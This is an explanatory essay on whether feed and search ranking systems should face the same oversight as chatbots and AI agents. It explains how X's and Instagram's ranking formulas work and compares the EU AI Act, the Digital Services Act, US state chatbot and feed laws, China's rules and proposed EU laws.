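# Should ranking and recommender systems be overseen like interactive AI agents?

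## Ranking systems, interactive agents and oversight

A ranking system is software that selects and orders items, such as the products on a shop's results page or the posts in a social media feed. A recommender system is a ranking system that selects items without being asked, or based on a person's past behaviour. Billions of people use such systems every day, but several recent rules on artificial intelligence apply only to systems that deal directly with a person, as chatbots do. A ranking system can affect what people read and buy without conversing with them, so it is not obvious that these rules should exclude it.

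One purchase shows how ranking systems differ from interactive agents. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who wants wireless earbuds for under $250. She can buy them in three ways. She can type "wireless earbuds" into a shop's search box, scan the results and buy the second pair listed. She can describe her phone and budget to a chatbot and buy the pair it recommends. Or she can tell an AI agent to get the best pair under the limit, and the agent compares the options, picks one and pays. Suppose all three routes end with the same earbuds at the same price.

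A lawmaker could have decent reasons for treating the routes differently. People can mistake a chatbot for a human being, or trust its fluent advice as they would a knowledgeable friend's, but they don't mistake a results page for a person. An agent that spends a shopper's money can also buy the wrong product before she has looked at anything. With the list, she sees rival products side by side and decides for herself. Abdollahpouri and colleagues, who work at Spotify, describe this division of labour as an "implicit contract" in which the system optimises and the user evaluates.

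European Union law already makes a distinction close to the one between ranking systems and interactive agents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) set out the scope of duties that have applied since 2 August 2026, including a duty to let people know when they are interacting with AI. Announcing the guidelines, the European Commission (2026) gave chatbots and AI agents as examples of systems that interact with people. A ranked list falls outside that duty because it doesn't involve a direct exchange.

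The case for drawing the line elsewhere starts from the fact that software chose which pairs the shopper compared, perhaps ten out of several hundred. The other two routes may also rely on ranking, because a chatbot or an agent has to find candidates somewhere and may well take them from the same shop's ranked results. A bias in the ranking can then affect the purchase even though no human looked at the list.

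### How a ranking system works

Platforms have published enough about their feeds for outsiders to follow one request from start to finish. When someone opens the "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, the system fetches that person's recent activity and the accounts they follow. According to the documentation X (2026) released with its code, it then gathers candidate posts, taking recent ones from followed accounts and finding the rest by searching the whole network. For that search, one model turns the person's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers match best. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen and posts from accounts they have blocked or muted.

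Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt the 2023 version of X's system from its published code and found a pool of roughly 1,500 posts per request. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, report from inside Meta, Instagram's owner, that Instagram narrows its pool in stages and that the late stage still scores a few hundred candidates each time.

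A learned model next predicts how the user would respond to each candidate. X's model produces fifteen probabilities per post. Most are for welcome responses, such as a like, a reply or a long look. Four are for unwelcome ones: marking the post "not interested", muting its author, blocking its author and reporting the post. The predictions are based largely on how similar users responded to similar posts, so *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophy paper on algorithmic filtering, compares the method to an actuary's.

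Instagram may predict a high chance of a like because the viewer likes nearly every post, rather than because this one stands out. Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the predicted chance of a like and the viewer's own past rate of liking posts. Meta's engineers have responded by adding separately weighted terms for how far a candidate post exceeds a baseline, such as that viewer's usual level.

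The system now has many predictions for each item and needs a single number to sort by. The usual method is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one response, and each w is a weight that sets how much that response counts. A negative weight lowers an item's rank. X and Instagram both use this form, although Instagram's live version also multiplies some groups of terms.

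Suppose the shop ranks three pairs of earbuds using the predicted chances that the shopper will click on each pair, buy it, or buy and return it. All the figures here are invented. In one version, the shop gives a click a weight of 1, a purchase 10 and a return −20. In the other, it uses weights of 5, 10 and 0.

| Earbuds | Click | Purchase | Return | Score with weights 1, 10, −20 | Score with weights 5, 10, 0 |
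|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.015 | 0.40 | 1.90 |
| Pair B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.66 | 1.20 |
| Pair C | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.60 | 1.50 |

Pair A's first score, for example, is (1 × 0.30) + (10 × 0.04) − (20 × 0.015) = 0.40. Under the first weights, the shopper sees B, then C, then A. The second weights reverse that order, although no forecast about her has changed. Li and Gao make the same distinction for X between the predictions, which are forecasts, and the weights, which express the platform's judgement of what each response is worth.

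In X's 2023 code, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5, so one expected reply counted as much as 27 expected likes. By August 2026, a reply's weight had fallen to about 5, equal to ten likes, while copying a post's link to share it had a weight of about 20, equal to forty likes, according to Business Insider figures cited in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026).

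Changing the weights may have little effect on ranking. When Li and Gao ran the 2026 weights through their reconstruction, using posts from the 2024 US election, the order of posts barely changed (it had a correlation of 0.995 with the old order). This is partly because the formula is a weighted sum, so enough predicted likes can make up for few predicted replies. Changing the structure of the formula had a larger effect. When the researchers held posts back unless the model predicted enough replies and quotes, low-credibility sources lost up to about 8% of their share of exposure. This was a simulation, not a test on live users, but it suggests that an inspector who looked only at the weights could miss the design choice that matters most.

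Instagram's staff choose a few top-level measures of success, and an automated search adjusts the weights on live traffic to raise those measures. Nobody sets the weights by hand, although the earbuds example implies that someone does. Because the search tunes all the weights together, adding one term changes the best weight for every other term. Chen and colleagues also note that a new term can go live within hours and be removed just as quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, which discusses the 2023 release, similarly notes that platforms change their weights often and that Twitter had already updated its published file once by the time of writing.

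Once every candidate post has a score, X's system lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the person does not follow. It then sorts the posts by final score and keeps the top of the list. A last filter removes deleted posts, spam and violent material, and a separate component inserts the advertisements.

The platform then records what the person does as they scroll and uses those records to train the next version of the model. The records show how people responded to the posts the system chose, but little about the posts it left out. In *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems*, Herlihy, Xi and colleagues (2025), who work at Pinterest, list this reuse of logs among the tasks that a platform starts itself, rather than those a user starts by typing a query. The same list includes interventions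 meant to bring about behaviour the designer wants, such as engagement and purchases, so some steering is an open and ordinary purpose of these systems. It is harder to determine whether this feedback loop also rewards a system for changing what people want.

Whether the user or the platform starts a task also matters for oversight. If a shopper searches for earbuds under $250, an outsider can check whether the results served that request. There is no request to check against when a platform shows a feed unprompted.

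### Interfaces, objectives and agents

Choice architecture is the way an interface lays out options, including their order, the defaults and the effort each option takes. Every shop page has one, so the term doesn't imply wrongdoing. A dark pattern is an interface design that deceives or pressures people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a countdown clock on an offer that never ends. A ranking can heavily favour one product without deceiving or pressuring anyone, so a ban on dark patterns alone would leave much ranking unaffected.

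A ranking system's target determines what it favours. When the target is an engagement objective, engineers train the system to increase clicks, watch time, likes or similar behaviour. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study led by Ziv Epstein, who says platforms use this objective because engagement is easy to measure. The researchers surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and compared the posts in each user's "Following" and "For You" feeds. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that fitted them. Epstein's explanation is that people often engage with what they disagree with. The finding is good evidence that engagement is a poor measure of what people say they care about. Showing that the feed changed anyone's beliefs or conduct would need a different kind of study.

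A feed with an engagement objective is a non-conversational optimiser, a system that adjusts what people see to raise a measured quantity, without exchanging messages with them. An interactive AI system exchanges information or actions directly with a person. The two overlap somewhat, because a feed also responds to the person using it, and every like or long pause can alter what comes next. But a feed lacks the explicit exchange in which the person says something and gets an answer.

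An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps and can act, for example by buying or booking. Abdollahpouri and colleagues argue that handing a decision to an agent works best when the person can state their preferences in advance, a machine can check the result and little is at stake. Buying the earbuds meets these conditions fairly well. An agent can verify the price and whether the pair works with a given phone, but not whether they will feel comfortable in the shopper's ears. She can probably return a bad choice.

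### What oversight can consist of

Oversight here means duties and powers that let someone outside the operating team examine, limit or correct a system. The main instruments are these:

- Disclosure: the operator tells people that they are dealing with AI, or what decides the order they see.
- User controls: people can turn off personalisation, clear their history or pick a different ranking.
- Risk assessment: the operator examines likely harms in advance and records what it will do about them.
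- Audit: an outsider tests the system or inspects its code, data and weights.
- Logging: the operator keeps records from which others can reconstruct what the system did.
- Human approval: a person has to agree before the system takes a given step.
- Incident reporting: the operator tells an authority when something has gone wrong.
- Prohibition: the law forbids a practice outright.

These forms of oversight do not suit the three routes to the earbuds equally well. Human approval suits the agent, which can stop before paying and ask the shopper to confirm. Abdollahpouri and colleagues also want agents to keep a record of their decisions that others can audit, and to hand control back to a person when confidence is low. These measures are harder to apply to a feed. Nobody can approve the ordering of 1,500 posts each time someone opens an app, although a company could require a sign-off before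 it changes the weights or the measures behind them. Incident reporting also suits agents better, because a wrong purchase has a date and a victim. If a ranking nudges millions of people slightly towards one product, there is no single event to report, and the effect may show up only in a comparison between groups of users.

Whether to oversee ranking systems like interactive agents therefore involves two questions. The first is whether present rules miss ranking systems, or whether consumer and online platform laws already cover what AI rules about interaction leave out. The second is whether the duties that lawmakers designed for chatbots and agents would suit ranking systems at all. Answering one question does not settle the other. For example, someone might think that the shop's list deserves close scrutiny and still see no use in a notice that the shopper is interacting with AI, since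 she never took the list for a person and the notice would not explain why pair B came first.

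## Legal duties that depend on direct interaction

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act applies to the shopper's chatbot but not to her list of results. It binds the provider, meaning the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. If the provider intends the system to interact directly with people, it must design the system so that they learn they are dealing with AI by the start of the first interaction. No notice is required if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, or if the law authorises the system's use against crime. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's FAQ page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

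What counts as direct interaction is harder to say. The European Commission gave its interpretation in *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026. The guidelines are non-binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, so the Court could still reject the Commission's view of feeds.

### The four elements

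The Commission reads the duty as having four elements. There must be an AI system, its provider must intend it to interact, the interaction must be direct, and it must be with natural persons (human beings, as opposed to companies).

A ranking system normally qualifies as an AI system under the European Union's AI Act. *Article 3 Definitions* (2024) covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs, and lists "recommendations" among those outputs. Simple automation, such as an out-of-office email, doesn't qualify.

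Interaction means "a bidirectional exchange of information or actions" with "a genuine conversational or responsive character". The person must be able to give some input, which can be text, speech or a physical action. The system must be able to respond with output that fits the context, whatever the type of content. One prompt and one reply are enough, and the AI can start the exchange.

An interaction is direct when the system itself communicates with the person, usually in real time or close to it. A customer who gets emails drafted by a human agent's AI assistant isn't interacting directly with the AI, provided the agent properly reviews the drafts. The interaction must also be with a natural person, which excludes software that exchanges data only with other software.

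The Commission's guidelines explicitly include AI agents that can deal with people while they make bookings, negotiate or buy things. An agent has to disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. It also has to identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as authorising a purchase. Two lawyers at the firm Stibbe point out in Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* that the guidelines go beyond the Act's wording by covering any agent "capable" of interacting with people, not only systems "intended" to do so.

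The Commission read the article more narrowly for ranking systems. Its examples of systems outside the duty include "AI-enabled recommender systems" and AI-enabled search "without generating or modifying content". Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act*, a summary of the draft guidelines, lists the same exclusion for recommender systems, so the Commission kept that exclusion after consulting on the draft.

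The table applies the four elements to a video feed, a search ranking, a shopping chatbot and a purchasing agent.

| System | AI system? | Two-way exchange? | Direct? | With a person? | Notice due under the guidelines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video feed | Yes | Arguable: viewing behaviour alters what comes next | Yes | Yes | No: the Commission excludes recommender systems |
| Search ranking | Yes, if it uses a learned model | Arguable: one query, one list | Yes | Yes | No, if it only retrieves existing content |
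| Shopping chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the AI is obvious |
| Purchasing agent | Yes | Yes, when it takes instructions and reports back | Yes, with its user | Yes, though not when it deals only with the shop's software | Yes |

A search page that opens with an AI-written answer is harder to classify. The exclusion for search doesn't cover generated text, and a single prompt followed by a single reply counts as an interaction. The provider may therefore have to provide a notice for the answer but not for the ranked links below it.

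The purchasing agent may choose from the shop's ranked results. The duty in Article 50(1) does not cover that exchange because it is between two programs. The shopper learns that an AI agent is acting for her, but the article gives her no right to know how the shop ranked the products.

### Does a feed interact with its users?

Two-way exchange is the only requirement the feed might fail. Suppose a viewer watches one short video to the end and swipes past the next after two seconds, and the app adjusts what it shows. The swipe is a physical action and the viewing time is information. The next video is content that the system selects based on both and shows immediately, with no human in between. The Commission also accepts that an interaction can begin with AI content "eliciting a human response", which is what an engagement objective trains a feed to do. The exchange can be conversational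 or responsive, so the lack of conversation doesn't rule the feed out.

There are reasonable replies to this. The Stibbe lawyers explain the exclusion by the "one-directional nature" of recommender systems. That is wrong about how data flows on X, whose system fetches the user's recent activity when they open the feed, but it is more convincing about what the user is trying to do. Someone who swipes wants the next video, and would make the same gesture in a fixed playlist. They don't mean to tell the system anything, even though it learns from them. The Commission may have used the word "genuine" in its description to capture this difference. Timing matters too, because a feed that ranks a whole batch of posts at once may show the next post without taking the last swipe into account.

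The guidelines also leave out systems that "only passively collect data" or that collect one-time feedback, as spam filters do. A feed isn't much like either, because it collects feedback continuously and keeps showing the user something new.

The Commission's other examples are hard to fit to a single principle. A single question and answer counts as an interaction, but a "single-turn" route planner doesn't. The Commission lists AI in home appliances and characters in single-player video games as systems whose artificial nature is obvious, which implies that they do interact. It could have treated feeds the same way, as interactive systems that nobody mistakes for a person. Platforms would then have had to show that the exception for obvious cases applied to them, and the Commission wants to limit that exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left".

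The Commission writes that recommender systems "in principle" do not interact directly with users, which seems to leave room for exceptions. The duty would probably apply to a feed that takes typed requests and explains its choices in a chat window.

The Commission's description of interaction, as worded, fits a responsive feed better than the exclusion suggests. Block (2026), in *Computer Law & Security Review*, found significant uncertainty about what "direct interaction" means, warned that the duty could become a symbolic safeguard, and called on the Commission to issue guidelines. The Commission has since answered the question for recommender systems, but it gave an example without a rule to explain it.

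### The case for treating conversation differently

The purpose of the duty is a better defence of the Commission's position. The notice is meant to help people make informed decisions about a system's outputs, avoid relying on it too much and calibrate their trust. It also serves the wider aims of Article 50 as a whole, which include reducing impersonation, deception and fraud.

The strongest reason to place separate legal duties on conversational systems is that people may mistake them for humans. Someone who makes that mistake may trust the answers or confide in the system because of it, and a one-sentence notice can correct it. A results page does not need this notice because it does not lead people to believe a human is writing to them.

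A chatbot can also influence a person in ways that a ranking can't. If the shopper says she is worried about battery life, the chatbot can write a reply to that worry, for her alone. A ranking system has to infer the worry from her clicks and choose from existing material. Experiments comparing the two can help show how much this difference adds to a chatbot's influence.

Another concern is that users may become emotionally attached to an AI. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) argues that an AI designed to respond to someone's emotional needs over a long period is no longer just a neutral tool and can become a means of emotional influence or even manipulation. The European Commission considers one notice enough in most cases, but expects repeated reminders where users may form emotional attachments, as with AI companions.

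Conversation also makes it easier for lawmakers to impose a duty. When a user tells a chatbot that they are thinking about suicide, the operator has a specific message to respond to and can prepare a response in advance. The operator of a feed can at most guess from a user's viewing pattern that they are thinking about suicide.

These are good reasons for extra duties on conversational systems, and the one about impersonation also justifies leaving feeds out of this notice. The concern about excessive use is less specific to conversation. The Commission gives the risk of "addiction-like behaviours" as a reason for repeated reminders, but people can also struggle to stop scrolling. The Commission notes that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already requires platforms to explain the main parameters their recommender systems use for ranking, and it treats that duty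 as complementary.

### Chatbot laws in the United States

American state laws on chatbots are mostly narrower than Article 50(1) because they mainly address companionship rather than interaction in general. According to the legislative analysis of California's *SB 243* (2025), the bill is meant to address the "emotional manipulation risks" of companion chatbots.

The duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) apply only to companion chatbots, although the law's definition of artificial intelligence is broad enough to include a feed. That definition covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments". To count as a companion chatbot, a system must have "a natural language interface that provides adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs" and be capable of meeting a user's social needs. A ranked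 list has no such interface. The law also excludes bots used only for customer service, so the earbud shop's chatbot could be required to give a notice in the EU but not in California.

California requires much more than a notice for the chatbots it does cover. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human, and must maintain a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

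The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) expressly includes systems that make "recommendations" in its general definition of AI, but its definition of an AI companion excludes most of them. A companion must be "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user". It must also remember earlier sessions and preferences to personalise the interaction, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. A feed stores users' preferences and personalises what they see, but however closely it matches their habits, it falls outside the law because it doesn't ask how they feel or hold a dialogue with them. New York separately excludes systems that a business uses strictly to inform users about its own products.

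Lawmakers elsewhere have taken the same approach. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve state laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve regulate systems that engage users through "ongoing conversational interactions", a phrase that by itself excludes ordinary ranking systems. Washington's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, repeats California's references to a "natural language interface" and "human-like responses" (Mayer Brown, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

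Washington also restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors. In the examples in IAPP's *A view from DC*, a chatbot mimics a romantic partner or presents purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going. The term could easily describe some feeds too, but the law doesn't cover a feed that holds a teenager's attention by other means.

California added to its rules on 10 September 2026, when the governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. The law requires chatbot operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). It was part of a package that also bans teenagers from "addictive" social media (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). California's lawmakers evidently see risks to children in both products, and chose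 to address them in separate laws.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China's Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to AI services that imitate a human personality, including how a person thinks and talks, and that offer users "ongoing emotional interaction" (translation from Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). The interaction requirement excludes ranking systems and many chatbots. The measures expressly exclude customer service bots, question-and-answer tools and work assistants that don't provide such interaction.

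Some of the conduct they forbid has little to do with conversation. Providers must not cater excessively to users, induce dependency or addiction, or use emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. They must show a reminder after every two consecutive hours of use and let users leave without obstruction. They must also file a safety assessment before launch and again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. A lawmaker could apply most of these duties to a video feed with few changes.

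Chinese regulators dealt with feeds first, in separate rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. These rules cover feeds, short video, search ranking and shopping recommendations, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview of the country's AI regulations. The newer measures supplement those rules, so a company that adds a virtual companion to its video app must comply with both.

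## Legal duties that reach ranking and interface design

China's 2022 rules apply to companies that use recommendation algorithms to provide information online, so they cover feeds even when users don't converse with them. A company must tell users that it uses such algorithms and publish their basic principles, purpose and main workings. It must also offer either an option that doesn't draw on personal characteristics or an easy way to turn recommendations off. It may not build models that induce addiction or excessive spending. A service that can sway public opinion or mobilise people must file details of its algorithms with the authorities within ten working days of launch.

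These duties protect adults as well as children, and most apply whatever the company's size. But the same rules require platforms to uphold "mainstream" values and spread "positive energy", which gives the state influence over what feeds promote as well as how they work. Fines under the rules themselves are capped at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), a trivial sum for a large platform, although regulators can also order a service to suspend updates.

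The EU and US states have chosen narrower triggers for these legal duties, such as the number of users, the harm done or the user's age.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, imposes most of its ranking duties on online platforms, which are businesses that store material supplied by their users and show it to the public. Social networks, video-sharing sites and marketplaces are examples. The Act defines recommender systems to include any automated means a platform uses to suggest or order information, even in answer to a search, so a feed and a marketplace's results page both qualify.

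Article 27 requires platforms to explain, in their terms and conditions, the main parameters of their recommender systems. They must name the most important criteria and give the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to switch between them easily. In the earbuds example, a marketplace would have to disclose that clicks, purchases and returns affect the order, but it could still choose the weights that put pair A first.

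Article 25 forbids platforms from designing, organising or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. A ranking is arguably part of how a platform organises its interface. However, Article 25(2) excludes practices already covered by EU data protection law or by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law on unfair selling since 2005. If a marketplace puts a false "only two left" label beside the earbuds, the directive applies instead of Article 25. Article 25 still applies when, for example, a social network hides its button for reporting illegal posts.

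The directive's test for material distortion is whether a practice impairs a person's choice enough to cause a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The directive also deals with ranking directly. Didier Reynders, then the EU's justice commissioner, said in remarks carried by EUbusiness that platforms must now give shoppers transparent information about how they rank offers.

Size determines the rest. Articles 25 and 27 exempt firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. Three stricter articles apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, once the Commission has designated them:

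- Under Article 34, they must assess at least once a year the systemic risks that their design and algorithms create, including risks to elections, fundamental rights, minors and mental health.
- Under Article 35, they must take reasonable and effective measures against those risks, which can mean changing the recommender system.
- Under Article 38, they must offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests.

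These duties come closest to overseeing a ranking for its effects on people. They apply whether or not a system is conversational. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, according to its German-language press release *Gesetz über digitale Dienste* (2026). OpenAI must therefore assess ChatGPT's systemic risks under the same articles that apply to Google Search.

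### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans certain manipulative uses of AI outright, and it applies to a ranking system as readily as to a chatbot. It has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, takes five conditions from the Commission's guidelines, all of which an authority has to establish:

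1. A company places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead to one they would not otherwise have made.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.
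5. A plausible causal link connects the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm.

Suppose a video app's model learns that one viewer watches longest late at night when it shows her clips about extreme dieting. It fills her feed with them, and she develops an eating disorder. The first condition is easy to meet, and the illness would count as significant harm.

The second condition is harder. The guidelines describe manipulative techniques as ones that exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or situational factors, which fits this case. Intent isn't required, so an engagement objective could lead to a breach even though nobody at the company meant to exploit or hurt her. The ban applies unless the result was incidental and the company had taken appropriate preventive measures.

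Evidence would probably decide the case. An authority would have to show that the feed impaired her judgement rather than merely giving her more of what she was already seeking. It would also need to separate the feed's influence from that of her friends, magazines and other apps. The company holds most of the relevant records.

The harm condition excludes smaller effects. If a shop's ranking leads the shopper to pay $15 too much for earbuds, she has suffered no significant harm. If it did the same to ten million shoppers, they would overpay by $150 million in total. The guidelines list scale among the factors that make harm significant, but the Future of Privacy Forum reports that, under the guidelines, the effect on each individual should also be material and significant. Article 5 is therefore badly suited to regulating the small, widespread influence that ranking systems are best placed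 to exert.

Two of the guidelines' examples, both involving systems that don't converse with users, show where the Commission would draw the line. A music service may detect a listener's mood and recommend songs to match, provided it avoids excessive exposure to depressive content. But a company may not use a predictive algorithm to aim advertisements for predatory loans and similar products at people in poor postcodes, which falls under Article 5(1)(b), a neighbouring ban on exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or social and economic situation.

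### American feed laws and the free-speech objection

New York and California regulate minors' feeds according to the data used to rank them. New York's SAFE for Kids Act (2024) defines an "addictive feed" as one that recommends or orders users' posts based on information associated with the user or their device. A platform may not show such a feed to anyone under 18 without a parent's consent. Search results and posts from accounts the user has asked to follow are exempt. The duties start 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules.

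California's SB 976, also from 2024, is similar. Until 2027 it applies only when a platform knows that the user is a minor; from then on, platforms must reasonably determine users' ages. Neither law requires proof that the feed harmed a child or changed what the child did. This makes them much easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation, but they also restrict harmless or useful personalisation.

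Platforms object that the First Amendment protects ranking as editorial speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. It returned both cases to the lower courts without a final ruling on either law. But the majority reasoned that a platform engages in expression when it compiles other people's posts according to its own content standards, much as a newspaper editor does. A state can't override those choices merely because it wants a different balance of views.

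The majority expressly left open the status of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no independent content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also questioned, in a concurring opinion, whether an algorithm that shows people whatever it predicts they will like expresses anyone's message. Real feeds are hard to classify on this basis. X's system, for example, ranks posts mainly by predicted responses and then removes violent material, so it both follows behaviour and applies standards. If a little content moderation were enough to make the whole ranking protected speech, hardly any large feed would fall in the category the Court left open.

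Later rulings have not settled the matter. In September 2025, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit left California's restrictions on personalised feeds in place. It found that whether a feed is expressive depends on how that feed works, so NetChoice, the industry's trade association, could not argue the point for all its members. The court did block a separate provision that would have hidden like counts from minors by default. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit held that if recommendations are TikTok's own expression, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for other people's content doesn't protect them.

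The objection is strong against a law that dictates which views a feed must promote, and the "mainstream values" clause in China's rules shows why protection from such laws matters. It is weaker against the New York and California laws, which let a platform rank posts by its own judgement of their quality as long as it doesn't use a child's data to do so. Duties to explain a ranking or assess its risks interfere even less with what a platform chooses to express, although American courts also limit how much a state can compel a company to say.

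### The proposed KIDS Act

The Commission proposed two further laws in late 2026. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can still amend or reject both. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September, covers minors' use of online services and AI systems. Unusually, it puts feeds and companion chatbots in one law, which California chose not to do. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, explains that the proposal's third chapter places duties on social networks, video-sharing platforms, games, app stores, AI companions and general chatbots. These duties cover subjects including addictive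 design, recommender systems, safe settings and purchases. All of these providers must treat users as minors unless they have established that the users are over 18.

Article 9 prohibits social media and video-sharing platforms from using designs intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. Its examples include autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that draw children back, and rewards that children lose if they stay away. Because the rule covers designs that are either intended or likely to have this effect, an authority does not have to prove what the designers wanted or that a particular child became dependent.

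Companions and general chatbots have duties of their own in the same chapter, but some of the rules differ:

| | Social media and video feeds | AI companions and general chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-by-design duties | Yes, including Article 9 on compulsive use | Yes, under separate obligations in the same chapter |
| Default assumption about age | The user is a minor | The user is a minor |
| Account rules | Generally none under 13, a supervised "mini account" at 13 and 14, an independent account from 15 | The three age tiers do not apply |
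| Supervision | Authorities under the Digital Services Act | Authorities under the AI Act |

The common chapter reflects a judgement that both products can keep children engaged for longer than is good for them. Splitting supervision could cause problems where an app combines the two, because one authority would examine the feed and another the companion. Galissaire notes that the proposal calls for the authorities to coordinate.

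The European Parliament may push for more. In November 2025, its members called for a ban on engagement-based recommender algorithms for minors, according to its *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*. Such a ban would target the measure a ranking system optimizes, whereas most of the Article 9 features concern how the app presents the ranked items and brings users back.

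### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. It would keep the directive's substance and add a chapter on digital markets. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, reports that the regulation would bind all traders that target EU consumers, with size affecting only the penalties. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in certain cross-border cases.

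Article 10 would forbid traders to build or run an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or to materially distort their economic behaviour in other ways. *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, points out that the wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but applies to every trader with an online interface. A shop that sells only its own stock isn't an online platform, so Article 25 doesn't bind it, but Article 10 would. An annex would also ban ten dark patterns without requiring proof of their effect, including suggesting that a product is scarce and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice.

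The definition of "transactional decision" in Article 3(3) may matter more for feeds than the blacklist. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that it would include continuing to use a service. Someone who watches another twenty videos would have made such a decision even though she bought nothing. If the feed's design manipulated her into staying, a regulator could call that a material distortion.

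Applying this to the ranking itself would still be difficult. A regulator would need to know when the viewer would have stopped if the videos had been ranked differently, and why that other ranking is the right comparison. People also watch for longer when they are shown videos they are glad to have seen, so extra viewing time alone doesn't show that a feed is manipulative.

For addictive design, the proposal avoids this problem by listing features. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) describes Article 17 as covering autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions. According to press reports on the draft summarised by *Beijing Business Today* (2026), these interactions are those that simulate a personal relationship to keep someone engaged. The duty is largely to provide a way to turn these features off, and it is similar for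 a video app and a companion chatbot.

Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, thinks an off switch leaves too much to users and compares it to cookie banners. The Commission considered having companies turn the features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly out of concern for business models and consumer experience. Among respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted such features to be opt-in.

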